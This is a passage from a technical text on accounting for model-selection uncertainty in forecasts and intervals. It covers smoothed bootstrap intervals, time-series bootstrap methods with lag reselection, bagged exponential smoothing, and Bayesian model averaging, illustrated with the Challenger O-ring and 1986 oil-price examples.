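and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. With $\rho = 0.8$, a t statistic of 1.6 leads the firm to drop price and shift the advertising estimate by 1.28 standard errors, while a t statistic of 1.7 leads to no shift at all. The smoothed estimate shifts by 0.35 standard errors in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

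Their formulas for coverage give the following results for nominal 95% intervals with $\rho = 0.8$.

| $\gamma$ | Naive interval after selection | Smoothed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 97% |
| 1 | 78% | 93% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 88% | 93% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% |

Smoothing removes most of the shortfall in coverage here. In Kabaila and Wijethunga's numerical work, the smoothed interval always has higher minimum coverage than the naive interval based on the same test.

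The smoothed interval does much less well against the interval from the full model, which always includes price. It guarantees only about 90% coverage in this example, so it should be compared with a 90% interval from the full model. The two have about the same expected length when price has no effect, but the smoothed interval is up to 28% longer when the price effect is moderate. An analyst who selects models to get shorter intervals therefore gains nothing. Kabaila and Wijethunga reach the same conclusion for other correlations and say that finding a good recipe for the width "is still an open problem".

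Kabaila and Wijethunga (2019), *On confidence intervals centered on bootstrap smoothed estimators*, later found an exception when the noise variance is unknown and the full model leaves almost no data to estimate it. With 25 observations, 24 regression coefficients and $|\rho|$ of at least 0.5, the smoothed interval was substantially shorter than the full-model interval when the doubtful variable had no effect, and it was never much longer. With only one residual degree of freedom, the 95% multiplier for the full model is 12.7 instead of 1.96, which leaves a lot of room for a shorter interval. The advantage fades as the residual degrees of freedom increase.

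The remaining undercoverage arises because the behaviour of the estimate depends on $\gamma$, and all these bootstraps use $\hat\gamma$ in its place. If price has no effect but its t statistic happens to be 1.7, 52% of the resamples keep price, although only 10% of new data sets would. If the true $\gamma$ is 2 and the t statistic happens to be 1, 26% of the resamples keep price, compared with 64% of new data sets. More resamples do not help, because the error is in the data they are drawn from. Leeb and Pötscher's results rule out a resampling scheme that avoids this error for every true value of $\gamma$.

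### Choices that a program cannot repeat

Step 2 of the algorithm works only if the analyst can write down every choice as a rule. Faraway, in *Data Splitting Strategies for Reducing the Effect of Model Selection on Inference*, considers this the most important defect of methods that rerun or model the selection. Each step in an analysis often depends on the result of the one before, and analysts use graphs in ways that are hard to describe exactly. An analyst may see a slight curve in a plot of the residuals and add a squared term. To bootstrap that decision, a program would have to process 1,000 plots and respond to each as the analyst would.

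Even in a well-specified analysis, the bootstrap usually leaves out some choices. In the cholesterol example, all 4,000 resamples used the same six polynomials, the same transformation of compliance and the same noise level of 22. If looking at the data influenced any of these choices, the interval does not account for that influence.

Computing time is also a limit when the candidate set is large. *Bootstrap Approximation of Model Selection Probabilities for Multimodel Inference Frameworks* describes an algorithm that fits every possible subset of the variables to each resample. With ten variables and 4,000 resamples, that takes about four million regressions, which is manageable. Each additional variable doubles the number, so longer lists require stepwise methods or some other shortcut, which the program must repeat on every resample.

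An analyst can still rerun the choices that followed a rule, such as stepwise selection or the lowest AIC, but the result accounts only for the uncertainty from those choices. If the analyst tried several models by eye before settling on the candidate set, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Faraway therefore considers setting aside part of the data before the analysis begins, so the analyst can explore the rest in any way without having to describe the process.

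## Resampling model choice in time series forecasts

The resampling algorithm for the 100 stores works because the order of the stores carries no information, but the order of the months in a sales series matters a great deal. Suppose sales follow the first-order autoregression with $\phi = 0.8$, and the firm draws months at random with replacement. Neighbouring values in the resample are then unrelated, so AIC usually selects a model without lags, which forecasts the long-run mean at every horizon. One month ahead, that model's errors have a standard deviation of $1.67\sigma$, compared with $\sigma$ for the correct model. The resulting interval is two thirds too wide, and the extra width does not measure uncertainty about the choice of model.

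### Two ways to keep the order

*Recent Developments in Bootstrapping Time Series* (Berkowitz and Kilian, 1996) describes two main ways round this. One is to resample residuals. The analyst fits an autoregression with $p$ lags and collects its residuals, which are roughly independent if the model is right. An artificial copy of the series starts from a randomly chosen run of $p$ consecutive observed values. The fitted equation then generates each following month, with a randomly drawn residual added each time. Because fitted residuals are too small, analysts commonly multiply them by $\sqrt{(n-p)/(n-p-d)}$, where $d$ is the number of estimated coefficients. With 50 observations, five lags and an intercept, this enlarges them by 7%.

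The other way is to resample blocks. The moving block bootstrap takes all overlapping runs of $\ell$ consecutive values, draws runs at random with replacement, and joins them until the copy is as long as the original. This preserves the order within each block but not across the joins. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.8, it falls to about 0.6 in copies made from blocks of four months and to about 0.77 with blocks of 24. But if the blocks are very long, only a few fit into each copy, and the copies are too alike.

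Berkowitz and Kilian looked for the best block size for resampling 190 quarterly values of the earnings-price ratio of US stocks. They fitted an autoregression with two lags, simulated 1,000 series from it, and measured how often 90% block-bootstrap intervals contained the true effect of a shock over the next 16 quarters. Blocks of 48 quarters did best, so each resampled series is made of four blocks. Earlier textbook illustrations had used blocks of three to five observations.

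### The selected model inside every copy

Residual resampling has no joins, but it builds the selected model into every copy. The earnings-price equation shows what this can cost. With the coefficients rounded, it is

$$y_t = 0.38 + 1.25\,y_{t-1} - 0.29\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Suppose this is the true process and an analyst has only 50 quarters of data. The second coefficient is about two standard errors from zero, so BIC would omit it in roughly 44% of data sets and AIC in roughly 23%. A model with one lag understates the standard deviation of the forecast error eight quarters ahead by 17%, so its nominal 95% interval covers at most 90% of outcomes. If the analyst resamples that model's residuals to create copies of the data, every copy follows the one-lag equation, so selecting the lags again on each copy does not recover the omitted effect. AIC would add lags in about 29% of the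 copies, but their coefficients would scatter around zero instead of $-0.29$.

An unnecessary lag does much less harm than a missing one. On average, one that passes AIC's threshold adds about $3.6\sigma^2/n$ to the error variance one step ahead, which makes the standard deviation 1.8% larger with 100 observations. A 95% interval loses less than one percentage point of coverage, even after allowing for the reduced residual variance. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) reports the same asymmetry for long-run forecasts, and that models with too few lags can produce spuriously tight intervals. Berkowitz and Kilian therefore prefer AIC to BIC for choosing the model that generates the copies. In simulations they cite, coverage was much closer to nominal with AIC in small and moderate samples.

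The sieve bootstrap, described in Bühlmann's *Sieve bootstrap for time series*, approximates the unknown process by an autoregression whose number of lags grows with the sample. The method is valid for a broad class of linear processes, so the equation that generates the simulated series need not be one of the models the analyst is choosing among.

### Reselecting the number of lags

The usual residual bootstrap selects the number of lags once, on the original series, and only re-estimates the coefficients on each resampled copy. Kilian (1998), in *Accounting for Lag Order Uncertainty in Autoregressions*, selects the lags again on every copy, an idea Guido Masarotto had also proposed in 1990. For a forecast, the procedure works as follows.

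1. Select the number of lags on the original series by AIC, estimate the model, and generate a copy from its residuals.
2. On the copy, select the number of lags again and estimate that model.
3. Use the copy's model to forecast from the last values actually observed.
4. Simulate a future value from the original model, starting from the same observed values, and subtract the forecast in step 3. The difference is one simulated forecast error.
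5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, without changing the original model, and add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors to the original forecast.

Steps 3 and 4 start from the last observed values because the firm already knows last month's sales and is uncertain only about the future and the model.

Kilian's own simulations concern impulse responses in vector autoregressions. A vector autoregression forecasts several series together from the past values of all of them, and each additional lag in a model of four series brings 16 more coefficients. An impulse response $\psi_j$ is the effect of a one-unit shock on a series $j$ periods later. These responses also determine the width of forecast intervals. For a single series,

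$$\operatorname{Var}[e_n(h)] = \sigma^2\,(1 + \psi_1^2 + \dots + \psi_{h-1}^2),$$

so a model that understates the responses also understates the error several steps ahead.

Kilian found that ignoring uncertainty about the number of lags can seriously undermine the coverage of confidence intervals for impulse responses. Selecting the lags again in each resample improved coverage in small samples with negligible extra computation. In large samples the choice of lags becomes clearer, and the intervals with and without reselection converge.

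Least squares also underestimates how long shocks last in short series, and reselection does not correct this. With a true coefficient of $\phi = 0.8$ and 50 observations, the estimate averages about 0.73. Copies generated with 0.73 give estimates that average about 0.67. At long horizons, the implied standard deviation of the forecast error is about 12% too small with 0.73 and about 19% too small with 0.67. Berkowitz and Kilian recommend correcting the coefficients for this bias before generating any copies. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* (2004) combines such a correction with Kilian's reselection to build prediction intervals.

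### Prediction intervals with an uncertain order

Alonso, Peña and Romo (2004), in *Introducing Model Uncertainty in Time Series Bootstrap*, extended Kilian's idea from impulse responses to forecasts, arguing that the two are closely related several steps ahead. They included model selection in the sieve bootstrap in several ways and used simulations to compare the resulting prediction intervals with existing methods. In *Introducing model uncertainty by moving blocks bootstrap* (2006), they resampled blocks of consecutive observations instead, which lets an analyst see how the selected order varies from copy to copy without first choosing a model to generate the copies.

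Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, tested a similar method. ARMA models are ARIMA models for series with a fixed level, and the order is the number of lags and the number of noise terms. The algorithm fits a long autoregression, simulates 1,000 copies of the series from it, and uses a bootstrap version of AIC to select one of 36 orders for each copy. Each order supplies simulated forecast errors in proportion to how often it was selected. The table gives the coverage and length of nominal 95% intervals for one-step-ahead forecasts when the true process has one lag, one noise term and normal noise with variance 1. If the model were known exactly, the interval would be 3.92 long.

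| Observations | Coverage, order selected once | Length | Coverage, order reselected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.9% | 4.55 | 98.7% | 6.51 |
| 50 | 90.4% | 3.96 | 96.6% | 4.47 |
| 100 | 93.0% | 3.65 | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| 400 | 97.0% | 4.36 | 97.8% | 4.62 |

Reselection raised coverage at every sample size, mostly by widening the intervals, and coverage often exceeded the target. With 100 observations, coverage was 2.4 points above the target for the reselected interval and 2 points below it for the ordinary one. The gain was clearer with heavier-tailed Laplace noise and 25 observations, where coverage rose from 87.0% to 93.4%.

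These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Under Lu and Wang's definition of coverage, each entry tests a single interval against 1,000 future values simulated from the fitted model, so a wrong model does not lower the measured coverage. The results also appear to contain a copying error, because all 16 figures for this process with 200 observations are identical to those for a different process with 25.

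The method also leaves out the between-model variance, which comes from the orders giving different forecasts. For each simulated error, the same order generates the future value and makes the forecast, so the errors include only the parameter error of every selected order. Kilian's procedure includes some of the between-model variance, because the model chosen for a copy can have a different number of lags from the model that generated the copy.

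How much the choice of order matters depends on the series. Gonçalves Mazzeu, Ruiz and Veiga, in *Model uncertainty and the forecast accuracy of ARMA models*, compared uncertainty about the parameters, the order and the distribution of the noise. At the moderate sample sizes usual in practice, uncertainty about the noise distribution mattered most. A later version, *Uncertainty and Density Forecasts of ARMA Models* (2018), adds that the effects can differ with sample size and horizon. Both versions concern stationary series, for which every candidate model's forecast eventually returns to the mean. On series with trends, the candidates' forecasts can differ far more, especially between models of levels and models of changes.

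Berkowitz and Kilian report that the standard residual bootstrap of an autoregression in levels is invalid if the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. The bootstrap remains valid if the analyst knows the series is a random walk and builds that into the model, but the analyst is often trying to decide whether it is one.

### Bagged exponential smoothing

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), in *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, remove the trend, resample what is left, and then add the trend back.

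1. Apply a Box–Cox transformation, a power or logarithm whose parameter the software estimates, so that the size of the fluctuations no longer depends on the level of the series.
2. Split the transformed series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.
3. Resample the remainder in blocks, because neighbouring values may still be correlated.
4. Add the trend and seasonal pattern back and undo the transformation, which gives one artificial copy of the series.
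5. Select and fit an exponential smoothing model on each copy and on the original, and average the forecasts.

Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, illustrate the method with 126 months of one M3 series and 99 resampled copies of it. On the original series, AICc selected a model with no trend and additive seasonality, which adds the same amount every January. It selected the same model on only 27 of the copies. On 28 it chose multiplicative seasonality (a percentage change every January) and no trend, and on 33 it chose some form of trend. In all, it chose 14 model structures across the copies.

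An earlier method by Clara Cordeiro and Manuela Neves (2009) also resampled series for exponential smoothing, but used the model structure selected for the original series on every copy. Its forecasts were often no more accurate than a single forecast from the original data. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the fixed structure may be one reason.

### Separating data, model and parameter uncertainty

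In bagging, each copy of the series has different data, may lead to a different model structure, and gives different parameter estimates. Petropoulos and colleagues built versions of bagging that vary one of these at a time and compared them on the 4,004 series of the M and M3 competitions.

- To vary only the data, they kept the original model structure and parameters and forecast from each copy.
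- To vary only the model, they counted how often each structure won on the copies, fitted the winning structures to the original series, and weighted their forecasts by those counts.
- To vary only the parameters, they kept the original structure, estimated its parameters on each copy, and applied each set to the original series.

The table shows the point forecasts' average symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

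| Strategy | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Select one model | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Full bagging | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Vary only the data | 13.95 | 14.48 |
| Vary only the model | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| Vary only the parameters | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| Weight all models by AIC, no copies | 13.60 | – |

Varying the model alone gave slightly better forecasts than full bagging in both families. It reduced the error by 1.8% for exponential smoothing and 4.9% for ARIMA. Petropoulos and colleagues divided the series into seven groups by competition and frequency, and with ARIMA, varying the model alone beat the single selected model in all of them. The ranking was much the same with two other ways of resampling the remainder.

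Varying only the data made exponential smoothing forecasts slightly worse, probably because each copy replaces the last few observed values with artificial ones, so the forecasts start from the wrong level. Varying only the parameters gave mixed results. On the annual M-competition series, it raised the ARIMA error from 17.26 to 20.45.

The average gains did not hold for every set of series. On the monthly M3 series, full bagging had the lowest error of any exponential smoothing strategy, at 13.63 compared with 14.14 for selecting one model. On the quarterly M-competition series, its error was clearly higher than that of selection, at 17.75 compared with 16.41.

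If the gain comes from uncertainty about the model, it should shrink as data accumulate. Petropoulos and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. The advantage of full bagging was not significantly related to series length, but for monthly ARIMA forecasts, the advantage of varying only the model fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional year of data.

Weighting by AIC needs no resampling and did best for exponential smoothing, which has a finite list of model structures. Petropoulos and colleagues did not apply it to ARIMA because the number of possible ARIMA models has no natural limit. Counting how often each model is selected across resampled copies of the series, by contrast, works with any selection rule. An earlier analysis by Petropoulos suggests that about 50 copies provide most of the gain.

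### Better point forecasts and interval coverage

Petropoulos and colleagues did not compare prediction intervals, so their results do not show that bagging improves coverage. Smaller errors alone would improve it only a little. On the M3 series, the nominal 95% intervals from `auto.arima` contained 88% of outcomes. If the errors were normal and became 4.6% smaller, as they did with full bagging, intervals of the same width would contain about 90%. Wider intervals would have to make up most of the remaining shortfall.

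The spread of the bagged forecasts leaves out the noise in the future value, so it is not a prediction interval either. Suppose the three structures chosen on the resampled copies of a firm's sales series forecast sales of 200, 212 and 208, with weights of 60%, 28% and 12%. Their weighted average is 204, with a standard deviation of 5.4. If monthly noise has a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is 11.4, so the interval should be 14% wider than one that allows for noise alone. The firm can build such an interval by simulating future sales from each structure in proportion to its weight and taking the quantiles of all the simulated values.

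Even this interval would probably be too narrow for many series, because all the copies share the same transformation parameter, trend and seasonal pattern, estimated from the original data. If the estimated trend is too steep in the last year, it is too steep in every copy, and the models selected on the copies will tend to produce similar forecasts that are too high.

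## Averaging forecasts over models by posterior probability

Petropoulos and colleagues weighted models by how often each came out best on resampled copies of a series. Bayesian statistics provides weights without resampling. The analyst gives each candidate model a prior probability of being right, before seeing the data, and Bayes' theorem updates it to a posterior probability using the data. The forecast is the average of the candidates' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Draper notes that statisticians had known the method in principle for decades, but that computing had only recently made it practical.

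### The averaged forecast distribution

Let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the candidate structures, $x$ the data and $y$ the future value. If one of the candidates is right, the probability of any outcome is its probability under each structure, multiplied by the probability of that structure and summed. For densities this gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(S_i \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, S_i).$$

The term $p(y \mid x, S_i)$ is the forecast distribution under structure $S_i$, including the uncertainty about its parameters. With a long series the analyst can simply use the best-fitting parameter values, because parameter error is then small. The weight is the posterior probability

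$$p(S_i \mid x) = \frac{p(S_i)\,p(x \mid S_i)}{\sum_j p(S_j)\,p(x \mid S_j)},$$

where $p(S_i)$ is the prior probability and $p(x \mid S_i)$, the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data under that structure.

Selecting a single model is a special case of averaging in which the analyst gives the selected structure $S^*$ a prior probability of one and every other structure zero. The other structures' terms in the denominator are then zero, so whatever the data, the posterior probability of $S^*$ is one and that of every other structure is zero. The average reduces to $p(y \mid x, S^*)$, the distribution used to compute the naive interval.

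Fragoso and Louzada (2015) point out that averaging has a better expected score than any single model under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the log of the density it gave to the actual outcome. This expectation is calculated as if the averaged distribution were correct, so the result assumes a reasonable set of candidate models and reasonable priors.

### The marginal likelihood and BIC

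The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters $\theta$, whereas ordinary fitting maximises it:

$$p(x \mid S) = \int p(x \mid \theta, S)\,p(\theta \mid S)\,d\theta.$$

This penalises complexity without a separate penalty term. Suppose a structure has one parameter, and the prior is about as informative as a single observation. With 100 observations, the values of the parameter that fit well span a range about a tenth as wide as the prior. The marginal likelihood is then about a tenth of the likelihood at the best-fitting value. With $k$ parameters the factor is about $n^{-k/2}$, so

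$$\log p(x \mid S) \approx \ell - \frac{k}{2}\log n = -\tfrac12\,\mathrm{BIC}.$$

Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, derives this formula by replacing the logarithm of likelihood times prior with a quadratic curve around its peak, which turns the integral into that of a normal density. The formula omits several terms that stay the same size as $n$ grows, so the error generally does not disappear even with unlimited data, although it becomes small relative to the terms that the formula keeps. If the prior is normal, centred on the estimate, and contains as much information as one average observation, the omitted terms cancel and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

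If all candidates have the same prior probability, the weights are

$$p(S_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_j/2}}.$$

Suppose the firm that is unsure whether price belongs in its regression gets a t statistic of 2 for price, and the noise variance is known. Including price raises the log-likelihood by 2, which multiplies the odds for including it by $e^2 = 7.4$. The extra parameter divides those odds by $\sqrt n$. With 100 observations the odds are 0.74 to 1, which gives the model with price a weight of 42%. With 10,000 observations the same t statistic gives a weight of only 7%. Selection by BIC with 100 observations switches models when the t statistic passes 2.15, which makes the estimate jump. Averaging gives the two models equal weights at that point, and its estimate changes gradually as the t statistic passes it.

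Draper keeps a further term, $\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi$, which multiplies a model's weight by about 2.5 for each parameter. In the discussion printed with the paper, Adrian Raftery replied that in his experience the term makes the approximation worse, and Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman saw no clear reason to prefer it. Draper answered that he had seen at least one example in which favouring complex models in this way improved calibration. The term does not change the relative weights of models with the same number of parameters.

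### Two models for one sales series

In the earlier example, the trend line had an AIC of 412.3 and the autoregression had an AIC of 412.9. Each model has three parameters, counting the noise standard deviation, so their BICs also differ by 0.6. With equal priors, the weights are in the ratio $1 : e^{-0.3}$, or 57% for the trend line and 43% for the autoregression. If the autoregression's AIC had been 460, its weight would have been less than one in ten billion. Unlike the naive interval, the averaged interval reflects how close the two models' scores are.

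Suppose the trend line forecasts sales of 200 five months ahead and the autoregression forecasts 180. With a noise standard deviation of 10 and $\phi = 0.8$, as before, the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 15.7 (parameter error is left out to keep the arithmetic short). If structure $S_i$ has weight $\pi_i$, forecast $\mu_i$ and error variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\mu = \sum_i \pi_i\mu_i$ is the averaged forecast, then

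$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{between models}}.$$

The averaged forecast is 191.5. The within-model variance is $0.574 \times 100 + 0.426 \times 248 = 163$, and the between-model variance is $0.574 \times 8.5^2 + 0.426 \times 11.5^2 = 98$. The total is 261, which gives a standard deviation of 16.1. More than a third of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right, which the naive interval omits.

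| 95% interval | Limits | Coverage if the trend line is right | Coverage if the autoregression is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, from the trend line | 180 to 220 | 95% | 48% |
| Averaged | 155 to 218 | 96% | 93% |

Almost all the extra width is at the lower end, because the model with the lower forecast also has the larger errors. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations would give an interval of 160 to 223, which is too high at both ends. The analyst should instead take quantiles of simulated values, as with the bagged forecasts.

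The between-model variance depends on both the weights and how far apart the forecasts are. If both models had forecast 200, it would have been zero, no matter how uncertain the choice between them was. More data reduce it only if they shift the weights towards one model or bring the forecasts closer together.

The same split works with more than two layers. Dustin and Clarke (2022), in *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance*, apply it repeatedly, for instance to scenarios and then to the models within each scenario. They use a bootstrap test to check whether a layer contributes less than 5% of the variance, in which case a forecaster could drop it. They caution that the relative sizes of the terms depend on how the forecaster divides modelling choices into layers.

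For someone who wants a single model for simplicity, the most probable one is not always the best substitute for the average. David Spiegelhalter gives an example in the discussion of Draper's paper, using Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights and six possible error distributions. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom had the highest posterior probability, 29%. One with eight degrees of freedom had only 18%, but its results were much closer to the average of all six.

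### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and the evening before the launch some engineers worried that cold would make the rings less reliable. The forecast temperature was 31°F. The lowest launch temperature on the 23 earlier flights had been 53°F, so any estimate of the risk had to extrapolate a long way.

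Each shuttle had six such joints, giving 138 records of whether the primary O-ring in a joint had eroded. In 1989, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression on temperature to these records and estimated the probability $p_{31}$ that a joint's primary O-ring would erode at 31°F. They had checked several other models before settling on this one, and Draper used those checks to choose six structures. Three have a linear effect of temperature but different link functions, the curves that convert the linear part of the model into a probability. Two add a term to the logit model, one for the pressure used in leak tests and the other for the square of temperature. The last has no temperature effect, as some people involved in the launch decision believed.

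| Structure | Mean of $p_{31}$ | Variance of $p_{31}$ | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log link, temperature | 0.97 | 0.009 | 28.2% |
| Logit link, temperature | 0.90 | 0.023 | 28.6% |
| Probit link, temperature | 0.85 | 0.033 | 30.0% |
| Logit link, temperature and pressure | 0.88 | 0.031 | 6.4% |
| Logit link, temperature and its square | 0.54 | 0.204 | 6.3% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.5% |
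| Average of all six | 0.88 | 0.047 | |

Draper gave the six structures equal prior probabilities and calculated their posterior probabilities with his version of the BIC approximation. Over the temperature range of past shuttle flights, the five structures with a temperature effect fitted the data well and their curves almost coincided, but at 31°F their predictions were very different.

The variance of the averaged distribution is 0.0473, of which 0.0338 is within models and 0.0135 between them. The logit model alone has about half that variance, 0.0227. Dalal and colleagues got 0.028 for the same model because they used a different method. The 90% interval for $p_{31}$ runs from 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in their analysis. Draper equates the information in Dalal and colleagues' distribution to observing about three joints at 31°F, and the information in the averaged distribution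 to observing about one.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from models with low posterior probability. From the figures in the table, the model with the square of temperature has 6.3% of the posterior probability but contributes about 43% of the total variance. The model without a temperature effect has 0.5% of the probability and contributes a quarter of the between-model variance. Averaging over only the three link functions would give a variance of 0.024, barely more than the logit model's, so an analyst who doubted only the choice of link function would have found almost no model uncertainty.

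These intervals are for the erosion probability $p_{31}$, not for a future event. For a single joint, the forecast chance of erosion is the mean of the distribution of $p_{31}$, which is 0.90 for the logit model and 0.88 for the average. The spread matters for events involving several joints, because all six share the same unknown $p_{31}$. With Draper's fitted distributions, the chance that none of the six primary O-rings would erode is about 0.3% under the logit model and about 2% under the average.

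Neither figure would have supported a launch, and Draper concludes that averaging strengthens the case Dalal and colleagues had made against launching. Michael Lavine warned in the discussion that if shuttles had made many more flights above 53°F, the posterior probability would have concentrated on whichever structure fitted best there. The variance of $p_{31}$ would then have shrunk towards zero, even though those flights would have given no direct evidence about colder launches.

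### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios, or sets of assumptions about supply, demand and economic growth. In their summary report they concentrated on the reference scenario, which they described as a plausible median case, but they warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

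Under the reference scenario, the ten models' predictions of the 1986 oil price averaged about $39 a barrel. Draper calculates that the spread between the models implies a 90% band of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Other institutions had made similar forecasts, and governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on them.

The band reflected only the disagreement between the models. To include the other sources of uncertainty, Draper gave each scenario a probability based on how many unusual conditions it required. The table shows five of the twelve scenarios, with each scenario's 1986 forecasts averaged over the ten models.

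| Scenario | Probability | Average forecast | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 32% | $39 | $8 |
| Optimistic (lower demand, a technological breakthrough, more OPEC capacity) | 4% | $29 | $5 |
| High oil price | 8% | $59 | $12 |
| Drop in OPEC production | 4% | $82 | $44 |
| Drop in OPEC production, and demand that responds little to price | 4% | $121 | $67 |

The remaining source is the error that a model would make even under the right scenario. The working group had not tried to estimate it, so Draper assumed a value. In the version he reports, each prediction has a standard deviation of 25% of the predicted price. He then drew 100,000 simulated prices from the 120 combinations of scenario and model, in proportion to their weights.

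The simulated prices had a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Of their variance of 895, 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within scenarios, and 178 from the assumed prediction error. The 5% and 95% quantiles were about $20 and $92, so the 90% range was three times as wide as the original band.

The actual price of $13 was still outside this range, and even below the 1% quantile of about $14. Draper argues that $13 was nevertheless "by no means out of the question", since the density there was about one eighteenth of its maximum, and he later describes the outcome as 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. That description makes the forecast look better than it was. In a normal distribution, about 14% of outcomes are more than 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, but this distribution has a long upper tail, which inflates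 the standard deviation, and less than 1% of its outcomes were as low as $13.

Averaging widened the range mainly upward, away from the actual price of $13. By the figures in the table, the last scenario, with a probability of 4% and an average forecast of $121, accounts for about half of the total variance. The optimistic scenario most resembled what happened, but its average forecast was still more than twice the actual price. Even if the forecasters had known that this scenario would occur and had used Draper's assumption about prediction error, their 5% quantile would have been about $14, so the actual price would have fallen just outside the 90% range.

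The working group behind the oil forecast chose the reference scenario because it judged it typical, not by comparing how well the twelve scenarios fitted past prices. People who relied on the forecast then gave the other eleven no weight. The failure therefore did not come from a data search, and bootstrapping a selection rule or splitting the data would not have widened the band. The example supports averaging over structures in general. The improvement is only partial, but a decision-maker with a lower limit of $20 would have hedged more than one with a limit of $27.

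### Thousands of candidate models

Six structures, or 120 combinations, are few enough to calculate one by one, but variable selection quickly produces far more. Raftery uses data on crime in 47 US states with 15 candidate predictors, which give 32,768 possible regressions. The answer to the question of interest depended on how the model was chosen. A 10% increase in the probability of imprisonment was associated with a fall in crime of about 1.9% in the model from stepwise selection, 3% in the full model, and more than 4% in two models that an economist had specified from theory.

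With few variables, a computer can calculate BIC for every subset. *10.2 The Gaussian linear model*, part of a textbook on Bayesian econometrics, does so for ten predictors, which give 1,024 models. *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models* (Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting, 1997) explains that with many more predictors, averaging over every possible regression is often impractical, and an analyst can instead sample the models or draw up a shortlist.

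#### Sampling

Madigan and York proposed Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, a sampling method that moves through the candidate models one small change at a time.

1. Start from any model.
2. Pick a neighbouring model at random, for example one that adds or drops a single variable.
3. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, move to it. If not, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, and otherwise stay.
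4. Simulate a future value from the current model, and return to step 2.

In the Challenger analysis, the chain would accept a proposal to add pressure to the logit model with probability $0.064/0.286$, or 22%, and would always accept the reverse move. In the long run, the chain spends time on each model in proportion to its posterior probability, so the simulated values follow the averaged distribution. The method needs only ratios of probabilities, so the analyst does not have to compute the sum over all the models in the denominator of Bayes' theorem.

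A chain can fail to reach good models if it has to pass through bad ones first, which happens easily when predictors are strongly correlated. Merlise Clyde raised this problem in a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), *Bayesian model averaging*. She suggested that for linear models, where the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, it may be more efficient to sample models without replacement and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, since revisiting a model adds no information.

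#### Occam's window

Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, proposed a shortlist called Occam's window. It excludes a model in either of two cases:

- The model is much less probable than the best one. They used a cutoff of 20 to 1, by analogy with the 5% significance level.
- The model contains a simpler candidate that has a higher posterior probability.

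To find the shortlist without listing every model, their algorithm compares pairs of models that differ by one term. If the smaller model is more probable, the algorithm rejects the larger one. If the evidence against the smaller model is strong, the algorithm rejects that model and all the simpler models nested inside it, which removes large parts of the candidate set at once. If the smaller model is less probable but the evidence against it is not strong, the algorithm keeps both.

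The reduction can be drastic. One of their examples uses data on six risk factors for heart disease in 1,841 men, and each model specifies which factors directly influence which others. Four models remained, with probabilities of 52%, 40%, 5% and 4%. Their other examples left one or two models.

The excluded models may together hold much of the posterior probability. Madigan and Raftery mention a regression study with 4,096 models in which it took hundreds to account for 90% of it. Suppose the best model has a probability of 2%, and 1,000 others have 0.05% each. Occam's window excludes all 1,000, which together hold half of the probability. Madigan and Raftery accept this, arguing that scientists discard theories that predict much worse than their rivals. They regard the shortlist as "an exact solution based on the way science works", not as an approximation to the full average.

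This argument is weaker when the forecast extrapolates. For the six Challenger structures, the 20 to 1 cutoff removes the model without a temperature effect. The rule about simpler models removes the ones that add pressure or the square of temperature, because the plain logit model is more probable than either. Only the three models that differ in link function remain, and the variance falls from 0.047 to 0.024, almost what the logit model gave alone. Draper advises looking for structures that are plausible given the data and whose forecasts differ substantially from those of the leading model. Occam's window selects only on plausibility, so it can discard the models that make the forecast uncertain.

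## Prior probabilities for models and an incomplete list of candidates

An analyst who averages over models decides before seeing any data which models to list, how probable each is, and how large its parameters are likely to be. With plenty of data, the prior for a model's parameters hardly affects that model's forecast, but it can still greatly change the model's weight in the average. The choice of candidates can also greatly change that weight.

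### Priors over subsets of variables

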